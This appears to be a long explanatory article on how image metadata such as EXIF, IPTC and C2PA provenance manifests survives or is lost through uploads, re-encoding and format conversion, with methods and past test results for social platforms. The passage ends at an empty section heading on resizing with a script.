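# Whether Image Metadata Survives Uploads, Edits and Conversion, and What That Means for Provenance Tags on AI-Generated Images

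## What an image file carries besides the picture

Image metadata is information stored in an image file alongside the picture, such as the date, the camera model, the photographer's name and sometimes the location. Most viewing software never shows it. News agencies began embedding captions and credits in the early 1990s, using a format from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), the news industry's standards body. Camera makers followed in 1995 with EXIF (Exchangeable Image File Format), the data that a camera or phone writes into each photograph. AI image generators now use metadata to record that a machine made the picture. A machine-readable statement of origin like this is called a provenance tag. Some provenance tags carry a digital signature, which lets software identify the signer and detect later changes.

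Metadata is easy to lose, and the reason lies in how image files are built.

### Inside a JPEG

A JPEG file starts with a two-byte marker, followed by a series of segments. Each segment opens with a marker for its type and a two-byte count of its length. Some segments hold the tables that a program needs to rebuild the picture. The compressed pixels come last and take up most of the file. The format also reserves sixteen segment types, APP0 to APP15, for whatever data applications want to store. A program that does not recognise one of these segments reads its length and skips it, so programs can add or delete this data without changing how the picture looks.

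EXIF occupies an APP1 segment. It uses the layout of TIFF, an older image format, with a directory of numbered tags and pointers to longer values stored elsewhere. The tags record the camera's make and model, exposure time, date, orientation and other details, often including a thumbnail of the picture. The location stored with an image, called a geotag, has its own sub-directory. The 2002 edition of the standard, from the Japanese electronics industry association JEITA, lists fields for latitude and longitude (each stored as three fractions and a letter for the hemisphere), altitude, satellite time and the satellites the receiver used.

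In December 2012 the magazine *Vice* published a phone photograph of John McAfee, the antivirus businessman, who was then on the run. The file contained GPS coordinates in Guatemala, and the authorities there caught McAfee two days later. He later claimed to have edited the coordinates to give a false location. Nobody could tell from the file alone whether he had, because EXIF metadata carries no proof of who wrote it or when.

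IPTC metadata, the standard caption, credit and rights fields, comes in two encodings. The older is the binary Information Interchange Model (IIM), stored in an APP13 segment. The newer is XMP, an XML text format created by Adobe and stored in a separate APP1 segment from EXIF. EXIF, IIM and XMP overlap, so the same fact can appear in a file three times. IPTC's *About Metawatch* describes a monthly scan of photographs on news sites that counts an image as credited if any of five fields has a value: two in XMP, two in IIM and one in EXIF. IPTC advises developers to synchronize matching EXIF and IPTC values, and most professional photo software now does so. A simpler program can update one copy and leave the others unchanged.

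The newest addition to image files is the signed tag, a signed record attached to the image. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes an open standard for these records, which it calls manifests and presents to the public as Content Credentials. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials* (2026), gives a manifest three parts: assertions, which are statements about the image; a claim, which gathers the assertions together; and a signature over the claim. A file may hold several manifests, one for each stage of its history. The last in the list is the active manifest, which software checks against the picture.

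A JPEG stores C2PA manifests in APP11 segments. Each segment's length is recorded in two bytes, which limits it to about 64 kilobytes, so a larger set of manifests must be split across several segments. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, version 2.2, requires these segments to be consecutive and in order. JEITA's *Exchangeable image file format for digital still cameras* (2024) describes EXIF version 3.0, which also allows APP11 segments to hold notes about regions of a picture. A program that deletes every APP11 segment removes both the manifests and these notes.

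A manifest can also hold a copy of the EXIF data. In C2PA's example of a signed photograph, one assertion contains the camera details and GPS position, and the coalition's list of supported fields includes latitude, longitude and altitude. A privacy tool that deletes the EXIF segment but not APP11 may therefore leave the location in the file.

### PNG, WebP and HEIC

Other formats have the same kinds of data in different containers. PNG and WebP files consist of named chunks, HEIC files of nested boxes.

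| Format | EXIF | XMP, including IPTC fields | C2PA manifests |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | APP1 segment | a separate APP1 segment | one or more APP11 segments |
| PNG | eXIf chunk | iTXt chunk | caBX chunk |
| WebP | EXIF chunk | XMP chunk | C2PA chunk, at the end of the file |
| HEIC | item listed in the "meta" box | item listed in the "meta" box | "uuid" box near the start |

Of the four, only JPEG has an established place for the old binary IIM, so IPTC fields in the other three depend on XMP.

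Under PNG's rules, an editor that does not support C2PA may keep an image's EXIF data but must drop the C2PA manifest once it has changed the image data. The difference depends on the last letter of the name of the chunk that holds each one. A lower-case letter, as in eXIf, means that a program may copy the chunk into an edited file even if it does not recognize it. A capital, as in caBX, marks the chunk as unsafe to copy after such a change, and C2PA specifies its chunk as "not safe to copy".

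In HEIC, the default format for iPhone photographs, C2PA puts its data in a generic "uuid" box, identified by a sixteen-byte number, because Chromium-based browsers stop playback when they encounter an unknown top-level box. JPEG XL, a newer format, can be stored either as a box structure or as a bare stream of compressed data, and the bare stream cannot contain a C2PA manifest.

### What re-encoding does

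Most of the losses happen during re-encoding, when a program decodes an image to pixels and compresses it again into a new file. Websites do this to nearly every large photograph, because a phone produces far more pixels than a web page needs. The steps are always much the same:

1. The program decodes the compressed data into a grid of pixels in memory. Each pixel is a few numbers for colour and nothing else.
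2. It resizes or crops the grid. Each pixel of the smaller picture blends several pixels of the larger one.
3. It compresses the new grid, discarding fine detail to save space. Even when the program skips the second step and uses a high quality setting, the resulting bytes almost always differ from the original ones.
4. It writes a new file: a start marker, the tables, the compressed pixels, an end marker.

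When software decodes an image file into a grid of pixels, the metadata stays behind in the old file, because the grid can't store a date or a credit line. The metadata reaches the new file only if a programmer added code to read it separately and write it back at the end. It can therefore be lost without anyone deciding to remove it, though some services do delete it on purpose, for privacy or to save bytes. The term "stripping" covers both cases.

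Copying the EXIF block unchanged can also cause errors. Phones often store pixels in the sensor's orientation and add an EXIF orientation tag that specifies how to rotate them for display. If a program drops the tag without rotating the pixels, a portrait appears sideways. If it rotates the pixels but copies the old tag, the viewer rotates the portrait again. The correct treatment is to rotate the pixels and update the tag. JEITA's EXIF standard includes guidelines that rank the tags for this kind of post-processing, but they are in an informative annex, so software makers are free to ignore them.

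A program can strip metadata from a JPEG without re-encoding it by copying the file segment by segment and omitting those that hold metadata, which leaves the compressed pixels unchanged. Docs.rs' *Asset handler architecture guide* for c2pa, a programming library that reads and writes manifests, requires the code for each writable format to include a function that removes the manifest and leaves a valid file. IPTC (2026) calls signed metadata "removable by design" and defends this on the grounds that many tools remove metadata for legitimate reasons and that forcing it to persist could harm compatibility and users' control over their own files.

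### Kept, altered, stripped, or no longer valid

When an image passes through a website or an editor, four things can happen to a tag.

Metadata can reach a new file with its values unchanged but no longer describe the picture. In 2003 a television presenter posted cropped photographs on a personal blog, and their EXIF thumbnails still showed the uncropped frames because Photoshop at the time did not replace the thumbnail after a crop.

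A metadata block can survive with some of its values changed, missing or garbled. A service may delete the GPS fields and leave the camera model. Accidental damage is also common, because a program that moves the data without correcting its TIFF pointers leaves them pointing to the wrong bytes. The private block where camera makers store their own settings is especially hard to carry over because its layout is proprietary.

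It can be stripped, in which case the new file has no tag.

The fourth outcome, present but no longer valid, exists only for signed tags. A manifest contains a hard binding, a cryptographic hash that stops matching if the bytes it covers change. The hash cannot cover the manifest that contains it, so the signer marks that part of the file as an exclusion range. A validator, the software that checks manifests, recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, programs can still read the tag, but the validator will report that it does not match the file. EXIF data can also be wrong, but it has no hash for a validator to check.

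A developer who wants to preserve EXIF data through a resize can copy the block across and fix a few values. Copying a C2PA manifest the same way produces a broken tag, because the resized picture has new bytes that don't match the old hash. This happens even though C2PA classes re-encoding and scaling as "non-editorial" changes, which don't alter a picture's meaning. To fix the tag, the software that changed the image signs a new manifest that records the change and refers to the earlier version. C2PA (2025) accepts that this step will sometimes be missing. An image may change without any update to its provenance data, and someone may sign a new manifest later. Trust in the image then rests on that later signer.

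C2PA allows a signer to extend the exclusion ranges to EXIF and IPTC metadata, provided that nothing an attacker might put there could materially affect how the image is interpreted. If the signer has done so, someone can change the EXIF date on a signed image and the tag will still validate. IPTC tells publishers that modifying signed content "in any way" invalidates the signature, which is a fair summary for the pixels but too strong for the rest of the file.

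### Two labels for an AI image

An AI generator can declare an image synthetic in two ways.

The simpler one is the Digital Source Type, an IPTC field with a fixed vocabulary. The value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" marks a picture created by a trained model. Related IPTC fields hold the name and version of the AI system and the prompt. All of this is ordinary text in the XMP block, so it survives re-encoding whenever the software copies XMP. A copied label is as reliable as the original, but that reliability is limited. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of these methods, classes EXIF and IPTC data as non-secure metadata, which anyone can easily edit. A free metadata editor can remove the label from a generated image or add it to a genuine photograph.

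The other way to label an image as made or edited with AI is a signed manifest. IPTC reports that OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all embed manifests in the images their systems generate, and that Samsung adds them to pictures edited with AI on its Galaxy S25 phone. A manifest usually records the use of AI in its signed list of actions, with the same Digital Source Type vocabulary. One image can therefore carry the label twice, unsigned in XMP and signed in the manifest, and one copy may survive an upload, edit or conversion that removes the other.

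A signature shows who signed the label and whether the covered bytes have changed since, but it does not make the label true. A validator reads what the signer recorded and does not examine the picture for signs of AI, so it cannot flag an AI-generated image that the signer did not label as one.

Two other techniques work on the picture itself, and software can use either to find a manifest that the file has lost. An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels that software can still read after moderate changes to the image. A fingerprint is a short code computed from how an image looks, and software uses it to find matching images in a database.

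### Does the record of EXIF predict the fate of signed tags?

In September 2026, IPTC found no embedded metadata of any kind in 89.3% of the news photographs it sampled. The French company IMATAG had put the figure at 80% in 2018. The two studies chose their images differently, but IPTC looked only at each article's lead photograph, which is the most likely to arrive with its credit intact, so its sample probably understates the losses. A harder problem is that scanning published photographs cannot distinguish those that lost their metadata from those that never had any.

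If signed tags are affected only by being stored in the same file as EXIF, they should disappear about as often. They may survive less often because, when an edit changes the pixels, copying the metadata unchanged preserves EXIF but breaks a signed tag, and under PNG's rules software that doesn't recognize the tag should drop it. But they may also survive more often, because a site that deletes geotags to protect its users has much less reason to delete a statement that a machine made the picture. Google and Meta, which run some of the largest services to which people upload images, also sit on C2PA's steering committee.

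## How to test whether EXIF and GPS data survive an upload

The tester writes known EXIF and GPS values into an image, uploads it, downloads the version the service returns, and compares the two files. Knowing the original values makes it possible to distinguish metadata the service removed from metadata that was never there. Most of the effort goes into repeating the test, because a service can keep a geotag on one upload route and delete it on another, and it may offer several versions of the same picture with different metadata in each.

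### Preparing the file

IPTC publishes a reference image with each version of its photo metadata standard. Every field in the image holds a test value, so a tester can see which fields a service removed or changed. For EXIF, the tester also needs a photograph straight from a phone or camera, with GPS coordinates, a serial number, an orientation tag and a thumbnail. ExifTool, a free command-line program, can list all of this data and write most of it.

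EXIF, IIM and XMP can each hold the photographer's name. If the tester enters a different name in each, any credit the service keeps or displays will show which copy it used. An AI-generated test image should also carry the Digital Source Type, because the service may treat it differently from the camera data.

Many services shrink an image only when it exceeds a certain size, so the test needs both large and small images. Bertini, Sharma and Montesi (2020), in *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?*, tested thirteen networks with ten images at each of three sizes: the network's standard resolution, 4128 × 2322 pixels, and 640 × 480 pixels. PNG files need a separate test because a service may process them with different code.

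Just before uploading, the tester should list the metadata in the finished file again and compute a cryptographic hash of the whole file. Some programs drop EXIF data on export. Flickr's *EXIF data FAQ* lists Lightroom's export settings as a possible cause when an uploaded photograph has none.

### Uploading by every route

Giudice, Paratore and colleagues (2016), in *A Classification Engine for Image Ballistics of Social Data*, uploaded photographs to ten services through a web browser and through the iOS and Android apps. In the apps, they used both pictures from the phone's gallery and pictures taken with the built-in camera. The changes to the file depended on the app as well as the service, and they trained a classifier to identify which kind of client had uploaded a downloaded image. The choice of browser made no difference. A thorough test therefore covers one browser and both apps,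 with the gallery and the in-app camera tested separately.

On a phone, the operating system may remove the location before the service receives the file. Android's photo picker, the system screen where people choose pictures for an app, does this by default, according to Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over your shared photo location data* (2026). In August 2026 Google confirmed a new prompt, "Include location info?", and Android will remember the answer for each app. Two Android phones could therefore give opposite results for the same service, depending on their software and the user's earlier answer. OpenBenches, a site that collects geotagged photographs of memorial benches, warns in *Android* that Android removes geotags in every browser and when people share photos over Bluetooth or Quick Share. It tells contributors to copy photos to a computer by USB cable.

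iPhones have had a similar problem. Sam W (2023), in *Uploading from camera on iOS unconditionally strips EXIF GPS location data*, reported to the developers of WebKit, the engine behind Safari, that web pages on iOS 16.4 received photographs without coordinates. iOS 17 added a menu that lets the user include the location, but only for pictures already in the photo library. A picture taken on the spot still lost its coordinates. A WebKit developer replied that the software converts new pictures to JPEG before upload and strips the EXIF data in the process.

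To find out where location data is lost, the tester can copy a photo from the phone to a computer by USB cable, check that the geotag is still there, and upload the photo from both devices. If the location survives the upload from the computer but not the one from the phone, the phone or the app removed it before the file reached the service's servers. This check also matters for signed tags. Deleting coordinates changes bytes that a hard binding normally covers, so a phone could break a signed tag before the image reaches any platform.

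Messaging apps can offer several sending modes, and a test needs to cover each one because they may treat metadata differently. In WhatsApp, a picture sent from the gallery loses most of its metadata, while the same picture sent as a document keeps it, according to *Sending encrypted photos while preserving metadata* (2020), from Amnesty International's Citizen Evidence Lab. The guide recommends document mode to human rights investigators, who often need to know where and when a contact took a photograph. WhatsApp also has an "HD" option, which still compresses the picture, according to MacRumors' *WhatsApp Now Lets You Send Photos and Video in Original Quality* (2023).

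Few reports of such tests state the route the images took, though doing so takes only a sentence or two. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), a study of how to identify the AI model behind an image, is a good example. It describes uploading pictures to Facebook albums and retrieving them through the site's "Download Your Information" function, using a dedicated channel on Telegram, and pasting images into WeChat's File Transfer Assistant while avoiding the "File" and "Original" modes. The study used default settings on all three services.

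### Downloading every version

For IPTC's *Social Media Sites Photo Metadata Test Results 2019* (2019), volunteers made up to three checks after each upload. They first checked whether the page displayed the caption, creator, copyright notice and credit line correctly. Then they saved the image with the browser's "Save As" command and read the metadata in the saved file. If the service had its own download button, they also downloaded the image that way and read the metadata in that file.

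Saving an image from the browser often gives a different file from the one a site offers for download. On Dropbox and Microsoft OneDrive, IPTC's testers could download the original with all its metadata, but the preview saved from the browser had none. Flickr also offered the original for download, but files saved from its pages had lost their XMP data.

Two academic tests of Flickr reached contradictory results, probably because they downloaded different versions of the images. Giudice and colleagues reported that Flickr deleted camera data, while Bertini and colleagues got back files that were byte-for-byte identical to the originals. The example file name given by Giudice and colleagues ends in "_h", which marks a version 1,600 pixels wide, while the one from Bertini and colleagues ends in "_o", which marks the original.

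The test also needs to examine the downloaded file, because a web page can show location data that the file lacks or omit data that the file contains. When someone adds a photo to a post, X may suggest location tags based on where the person is or where they took the photo. A location the user picks appears with the post, but it is not evidence that the image file contains coordinates. Flickr users can take a photo off the site's map, but Flickr's *Adding & removing photos to your map* explains that geodata uploaded with a photo stays in the original file's EXIF data, and advises anyone worried about this to hide the EXIF data and restrict downloads. iNaturalist, where people post sightings of plants and animals, strips metadata from the file but displays it on the photo's web page, according to a reply in the forum thread *Is EXIF data automatically stripped from uploaded photos*.

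The tester should download while logged out, or from a second account. Flickr lets owners hide their EXIF data from others but still shows it to the owners, so a test from the uploading account would wrongly suggest that everyone can see it.

### Comparing the two files

Bertini and colleagues compared each downloaded image with its original in four ways: the file name, a hash of the whole file, the pixels alone, and the metadata alone. The name says little, because almost every service renames uploads. The other comparisons, together with the image's width and height, usually show what the service did:

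| What still matches the original | What the service did |
|---|---|
| The hash of the whole file | Returned the original untouched |
| The pixels, but not the hash | Changed the metadata without re-encoding |
| The width and height, but not the pixels | Re-encoded the image at the same size |
| None of these | Resized and re-encoded the image |

For JPEG files, you can also compare the quantization tables of the original and the uploaded copy. JPEG turns each block of 8 × 8 pixels into 64 numbers that describe its coarse and fine detail, then divides each number by an entry in a quantization table and rounds the result. Larger entries discard more detail. Every JPEG file includes its tables because a decoder needs them to rebuild the picture, and the free program djpeg can print them. If the copy's tables differ from the original's, some program has compressed the image again. Services also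 tend to use their own tables. *TrueFake* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of fake images, put 60,000 pictures through each of three social networks and recorded each network's range of JPEG quality and resizing rules.

File size alone can mislead. Bertini and colleagues found that most networks made files much smaller, but Viber made the 640 × 480 images 46.5% larger on average, because it saved them at a higher quality setting than the originals had.

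The metadata needs a field-by-field comparison, since a service may treat some fields differently. An odd value may also come from the program that read it, so reading a suspicious file with a second program is an easy precaution. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a large dataset of images collected from the web, found about 102,000 pictures with GPS tags. The recorded tags were malformed, so the researchers had to extract them again for a random sample of 5,000. The count also shows that many geotags reach the open web, even though the biggest social networks remove them.

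Testers should date every result because services change how they process pictures. While Giudice and colleagues were running their tests, Twitter raised its limit for leaving pictures at full size from 1,024 to 2,048 pixels. Testers should also upload the same picture from two accounts, because some services write different metadata into it for different users.

### Ten services in 2016

Giudice and colleagues took photographs with eight devices, from a Canon SLR to an iPad mini, and collected 2,720 images after uploading to ten services. The results are too old to show how any particular service behaves now, and two of the ten, Google+ and Tinypic, have since closed. They are still useful because the researchers recorded re-encoding and metadata loss separately.

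| Service | EXIF that identifies the camera | Other EXIF | Resized if the longest side exceeded | Re-compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | deleted | deleted | 960 or 2,048 pixels, depending on quality | always |
| Google+ | kept | kept or edited | 2,048 pixels | above 2,048 pixels |
| Flickr | deleted | kept or edited | depended on options | depended on options |
| Tumblr | kept | kept or edited | 1,280 pixels | above 1,280 pixels |
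| Imgur | deleted | deleted | never | above 5.45 MB |
| Twitter | deleted | deleted | 2,048 pixels | always |
| WhatsApp | deleted | deleted | 1,600 pixels | always |
| Tinypic | kept | kept or edited | 1,600 pixels | above 1,600 pixels |
| Instagram | deleted | deleted | 1,080 pixels | always |
| Telegram | deleted | deleted | 2,560 pixels | always |

The Tumblr row needs caution because, according to the paper's text, Tumblr does not change image sizes. The table also has no column for GPS. Coordinates fall under "other EXIF", so "kept or edited" does not show whether the location survived.

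Re-compression and EXIF deletion are separate processes, although all five services that re-compressed every image also deleted all EXIF data. Google+ re-compressed large images but kept the camera data, so its software must have copied the data into the new file. Imgur deleted EXIF data even from images under 5.45 MB, which it did not re-compress.

On Google+, re-compression would have broken a signed tag on any large image, even if the software had copied the tag. Imgur left the pixels of a small image unchanged, but a manifest would normally have failed there too, because its hash also covers the EXIF bytes that Imgur removed.

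Bertini and colleagues later found more mixed results. Twitter still erased everything, while Flickr and Google+ returned files untouched at every size. Tumblr removed only the fields related to the thumbnail. Seven others, including Instagram, WhatsApp and Telegram, kept a few general descriptions and camera settings, usually without GPS data. A tester who checks only whether a downloaded file has any EXIF data would conclude that the metadata had survived on these seven, even though the location was gone in most cases.

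### IPTC's tests from 2013 to 2019

IPTC tested social media sites in 2013, 2016 and 2019. It campaigns for services to keep embedded metadata, so it has a stake in the results, but anyone can repeat the tests using its published procedure.

The 2013 test drew attention because many photographers had assumed that their credits travelled with their pictures. Price reported at the time, in *Facebook, Twitter Called Out for Deleting Photo Metadata*, that Facebook, Twitter and Flickr all deleted identifying data at some stage of uploading or downloading. David Riecks, a photographer who took part in the test, described the shock this caused in PetaPixel's *Study Looks Into Whether Photo Websites Play Nicely with Copyright Metadata* (2013). Some countries were then passing laws on "orphan works", whose owners nobody can identify, and Riecks worried that a photograph without its credit might look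 like one. IPTC's managing director, Michael Steidl, told Apogee Photo Magazine that eight other services, including Dropbox, Google+, Pinterest and Tumblr, preserved metadata whenever a user saved an image.

In 2016 IPTC evaluated fifteen sites and gave only one, Behance, a favourable result for both keeping and displaying metadata. Ten removed at least some metadata from downloaded images. On some sites, an image downloaded at its original dimensions kept its metadata, but a rescaled copy had none. Steidl suggested that the sites' quality checkers "might not be aware that their software strips metadata inadvertently". The pattern fits that explanation, since re-encoding loses metadata by default.

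As of 2019, Behance kept metadata in saved files, and fotocommunity, a German photo site, let users download the original. Google Photos also offered the original, but copies saved from its pages lost their IIM data. The free stock photo sites Pexels, Pixabay and Unsplash removed metadata even from files downloaded through their own buttons. Instagram showed no embedded metadata and offered no way to save or download a picture.

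Facebook removed all EXIF fields in 2016 but had improved slightly by 2019, when it kept a few rights-related fields, according to IPTC. It kept the creator and copyright notice in both EXIF and IIM. In IIM, it also kept the creator's job title, the credit line, the source and the description writer's name. It deleted everything in XMP.

The Digital Source Type is stored in XMP, so that choice could have removed the AI label from a generated image uploaded to Facebook in 2019 while keeping the creator's name. Someone who tested only the copyright fields would have concluded that Facebook preserved metadata.

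### The fields Facebook adds

In IPTC's 2016 and 2019 tests, Facebook also wrote its own values into two IIM fields, Instructions and Job Id. The Instructions value began with "FBMD". When the testers saved an image from Facebook and had another user upload it again, the Instructions value stayed the same and the Job Id changed.

In 2019, news outlets ran headlines about Facebook tracking people through hidden codes in photos. IPTC looked for documentation from Facebook, found none, and declined to guess what the values were for.

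Bertini and colleagues had examined the same fields more closely, under their older names, Special Instructions and Original Transmission Reference, and a third field, Current IPTC Digest. They ran three further tests:

- They uploaded an image twice to the same profile. The Instructions value was the same even after 24 hours, while the other two values changed within seconds.
- They downloaded one uploaded image from the original profile, from a second profile that was visiting it, and from that profile after it had shared the picture. All three values stayed the same.
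- They repeated the sharing test with one profile connecting through a VPN that placed it in Russia, China, the United States or the United Kingdom. Again nothing changed.

The values therefore depended on the upload, not on who viewed the picture or where. The digest is a hash of the other IPTC data in the file, so a new Job Id would change it. The Instructions value looks more like an identifier for the image, since it stayed the same after both a change of user and a second upload. Such an identifier could let Facebook recognize a picture that was downloaded and uploaded again, but only if the metadata was still there. Anyone can delete the metadata, and Bertini and colleagues concluded that it was unsuitable for proving who made a picture.

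These fields also show that Facebook removes all other metadata by choice. Its software writes metadata into the images it re-encodes, so it could also have kept a location or a Digital Source Type.

### The main services in 2025 and 2026

Platforms' help pages don't always explain what currently happens to image metadata. X's page on posting photos covers stickers, filters and location labels but not embedded metadata. Flickr does explain that downloaded photos contain the EXIF data they had when uploaded, and that any title, description or tags added later come in a separate file when users request their account data.

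The operators of GoWin Tools' *Do Social Media Platforms Actually Strip Metadata?* (2026) tested the main services in April 2026. This is weak evidence. GoWin Tools offers a program for removing metadata, so it benefits when readers worry about leaks, and its references include an unrelated paper on pressure-sensitive phone locks. It does describe its test file: a 4032 × 3024 photograph from a Pixel 8 phone with GPS coordinates, a serial number, an XMP block and a thumbnail. These were its results:

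| Service | How the image went in | EXIF and GPS in the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram, Facebook, Threads | ordinary upload | gone, with a new image ID from Meta |
| X | ordinary or "original quality" upload | gone |
| Reddit | upload to Reddit's own image host | gone |
| WhatsApp, Telegram | as a photo | gone |
| WhatsApp, Telegram | as a document or file | intact |
| Signal | as a photo or a file | gone |
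| Discord | desktop or mobile upload | intact |

The WhatsApp rows have the best support. Citizen Evidence Lab described the same split between photo and document modes in 2020. Office Watch sent a 4032 × 1960 pixel photo in photo mode, and it arrived without its GPS data. Its dimensions had shrunk to 1600 × 777 pixels and its file size from 3.1 MB to 453 KB. Giudice and colleagues measured the same 1,600-pixel limit in 2016. Facebook's new image ID also fits the older tests, though GoWin Tools does not say which field held it.

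The Discord row is much less certain. In a privacy forum thread, *Does discord remove metadata from images?*, one user quotes a January 2018 message from Discord saying that it stripped "EXIF geocoding data mostly", but GoWin Tools reports that full GPS coordinates came through. Discord may have changed its practice since then, or one of the two accounts may be wrong. In *Image metadata getting removed*, a thread on Discord's own support forum, a user complains that an update stripped all text metadata from images. This affected people who shared chatbot characters as pictures with the character's definition inside the file, and people who shared AI-generated images that contained the prompts and settings used to make them.

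The complaint and the 2026 test need not conflict, because the complaint concerns text blocks and the test concerns camera data in a JPEG. But according to the complaint, the update also affected pictures posted before it. A file that kept its metadata at upload may therefore lose it later, so a tester should download old test images again from time to time. Anyone who wants to keep a location private should assume that Discord may leave it in the file until they have run their own test.

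GoWin Tools also found that some PNG files uploaded to X kept their text chunks, even though X removed EXIF and XMP. PNG stores XMP in one of those text chunks, and some image generators write their prompts in text chunks too. A JPEG test therefore can't settle whether an AI label in a PNG survives on X, so PNGs need a separate test.

The tests in this section cover only ordinary metadata. Tests of signed tags on the same platforms are fewer and more recent, and they also cover what platforms do with a tag after reading it.

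### Why services strip metadata

Privacy is the reason that services and their defenders mention most for removing metadata. A geotag can reveal a home address, and most people who post a photograph do not know it is there. The risk is plainest on sites like eBay and Craigslist, where a thief could use the photo in a bicycle advertisement to find the garage. *Do your online photos respect your privacy?*, by the security company Kaspersky, reports that both sites deleted metadata when tested, at a time when Google+ was still running. AT Protocol's *HTTP requests*, part of the documentation for the system behind the social network Bluesky, suggests that servers might strip EXIF data to prevent leaks of GPS coordinates. It also warns that software for parsing media files is a notorious source of security holes, and a server must parse an image to find its EXIF data, so removing the data can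 itself create a security risk.

Reducing file size is another reason to strip metadata, though EXIF alone adds little to a large picture. A single EXIF segment in a JPEG holds at most about 64 kilobytes, roughly 2% of a 3.1 MB photograph. The same segment would be several times larger than a 10-kilobyte thumbnail, and busy sites send out enormous numbers of thumbnails. Most of the saving on large photographs comes from shrinking and recompressing them, which may remove the metadata as a side effect.

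Steidl suspected in 2016 that software defaults were the reason images lost their metadata. GoWin Tools saw the same pattern ten years later. Services that re-encoded images for display tended to lose the metadata, while services that stored and forwarded the file kept it. Apple's iMessage was an exception because it preserved the EXIF data even when it shrank very large images.

What could change depends on why the metadata is lost. If a resizing program drops it by accident, a developer can fix that with a few lines of code, at least for unsigned data. A service that deletes metadata to protect its users has to choose which fields to delete. Facebook showed in 2019 that a very large platform could do this, keeping the copyright notice and removing the rest. A service that wanted to keep AI labels and drop coordinates would need to select fields in XMP the same way.

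### What the service keeps

A service may keep a photo's location even when the public copy has no geotag. Kaspersky's testers found that Facebook removed EXIF data from the pictures it showed. When they requested an archive of their own account, it contained a description file with the photos' geotags and the IP addresses used to upload them.

A Facebook representative confirmed part of this for Consumer Reports' *How a Photo's Hidden 'Exif' Data Exposes Your Personal Information*, written around the end of 2019, saying that the company collected and processed EXIF data, including the device's make and model, the camera settings and the date. Facebook and the other companies that Consumer Reports asked, including Apple, Google and Imgur, said they did not use EXIF data to target advertising. Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in force since December 16, 2025, lists "metadata about content"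 among the information the company uses to personalize its products, to promote safety and for several other purposes. The phrase is broad enough to include EXIF data, but the policy does not specify how long Meta keeps a particular photo's coordinates.

An upload test should therefore end with a request for the account's data, where the service offers one. The tester checks the images in the archive and any HTML or JSON files beside them, since those files may contain a location even when the image doesn't. Any coordinates found there prove that the service kept them, but a company can leave data out of an archive, so finding none doesn't prove that they were deleted. Consumer Reports recommends that people who don't want the service to have the location at all remove the EXIF data before uploading.

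## How to keep metadata through editing, conversion and web publishing

Phones, converters, editors, publishing systems and delivery networks all write new copies of a photograph, and any of those copies can lose or change the metadata. Most of these tools have a setting that controls whether metadata is kept, but their defaults differ. A geotagged phone photo reaches a news site with its location only if every tool along the way is set to keep it, because later tools cannot restore data that an earlier one left out.

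### On the phone

Android keeps a photo's coordinates in the stored file but hides them from most apps. To read them, an app must request the ACCESS_MEDIA_LOCATION permission and then separately ask for the original bytes, according to Android Developers' *Access media files from shared storage*. Sharkey's change to Android's source code, *Redact location Exif tags when no permission*, exempts pictures that the app created itself. A photo may therefore keep its geotag when sent from the camera app but lose it when sent from another app.

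Lund (2025), in *ACCESS_MEDIA_LOCATION permission required to prevent stripping exif data when transferring files*, reported to the free-software project KDE that photos lost their GPS data during transfer to another device when the sharing app lacked this permission. A gallery app on the phone still showed the location, so the sender may not notice the loss.

Android's photo picker also removes the location unless the user accepts the new "Include location info?" prompt. The first app to support the prompt was the photo editor Snapseed, according to Android Authority's *This fan-favorite image editor is the first app to support Android's new* (2026). Choosing "Include location" leaves the EXIF data untouched. The choice matters most with an editor, which can't export coordinates it never received.

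On an iPhone, the settings are under Options at the top of the share menu. Apple's *Share photos and videos on iPhone* lists a Location switch and three file format choices: Automatic, Current and Most Compatible. Current prevents a conversion, while Most Compatible may turn the picture into a JPEG. The All Photos Data switch sends the original file with its metadata and edit history, but only through AirDrop or an iCloud link. In the Apple support forum thread *How to disable photo location sharing while retaining location visibility on iPhone?*, a reply to Daisyq07 (2025) gives the same steps for the Location switch on iOS 26.

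A screenshot is a new file made from the pixels on the phone's display. It has the dimensions of the screen and the time of the screenshot, but no camera details, coordinates, credits or manifest from the original, and no setting changes this. Android keeps screenshots and photographs in the same image collection, which makes it easy to send the wrong one.

### Converting HEIC to JPEG

Converting a photo from HEIC to JPEG re-encodes it, so the metadata survives only if the converter copies it, and some converters do not. The iOS software that converts new pictures for web pages drops their EXIF data, as WebKit's developers acknowledged in 2023. The safest course is to send the HEIC file with the format set to Current, convert it on a computer, and compare the metadata of the two files.

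ImageMagick, a free command-line program, copies metadata into the new file unless the command includes an option that removes it. Copying a signed tag doesn't keep it valid, though. HEIC and JPEG, for example, store manifests in different containers, and the converted file's bytes no longer match the hash in the original manifest.

The target format also matters. The widely used JavaScript image library sharp cannot write EXIF data to TIFF files, according to its manual, *Output options*. PNG and WebP have no established place for the old binary IPTC fields, so a credit stored only in those fields is lost unless the converter rewrites it as XMP.

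### Exporting from an editor

In Photoshop, Save As keeps the metadata, sometimes more of it than the user wants. A designer who posts on Adobe's forum as Iuigidesu found the contents of layers in saved files. Export As offers only two metadata settings, "None" and "Copyright and Contact Info", and neither keeps a geotag.

The second choice does not create a credit either. Sue.Martin.1 (2019), in *How to add Metadata during export in Photoshop 2019*, selected it and found that Photoshop added no metadata beyond what the file already had. Photographers who want a credit in the exported copy need to fill in the fields before exporting.

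An older command, Save for Web, has a metadata menu that includes "All". The Association of Medical Illustrators (AMI, 2016) recommended that setting to its members and warned that both export commands defaulted to "None".

jjwithers (2017), in *P*, a request on Adobe's forum, asked for an Export As option that keeps keywords and descriptions. The request was still open in February 2026, when another photographer added that many competitions ask for EXIF data in order to keep out AI-generated entries. That rule penalizes honest entrants who use Export As. It does little to stop a cheat, who can write camera data into a generated image with free software.

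Photoshop's export dialog has a separate section for signed tags, "Content Credentials (Beta)", which works only for JPG and PNG, according to Adobe's *Export your work with Content Credentials*, updated in December 2025. Someone who chooses "Copyright and Contact Info" but overlooks this section gets a credit line in the new file but no new signature.

### Resizing with a script

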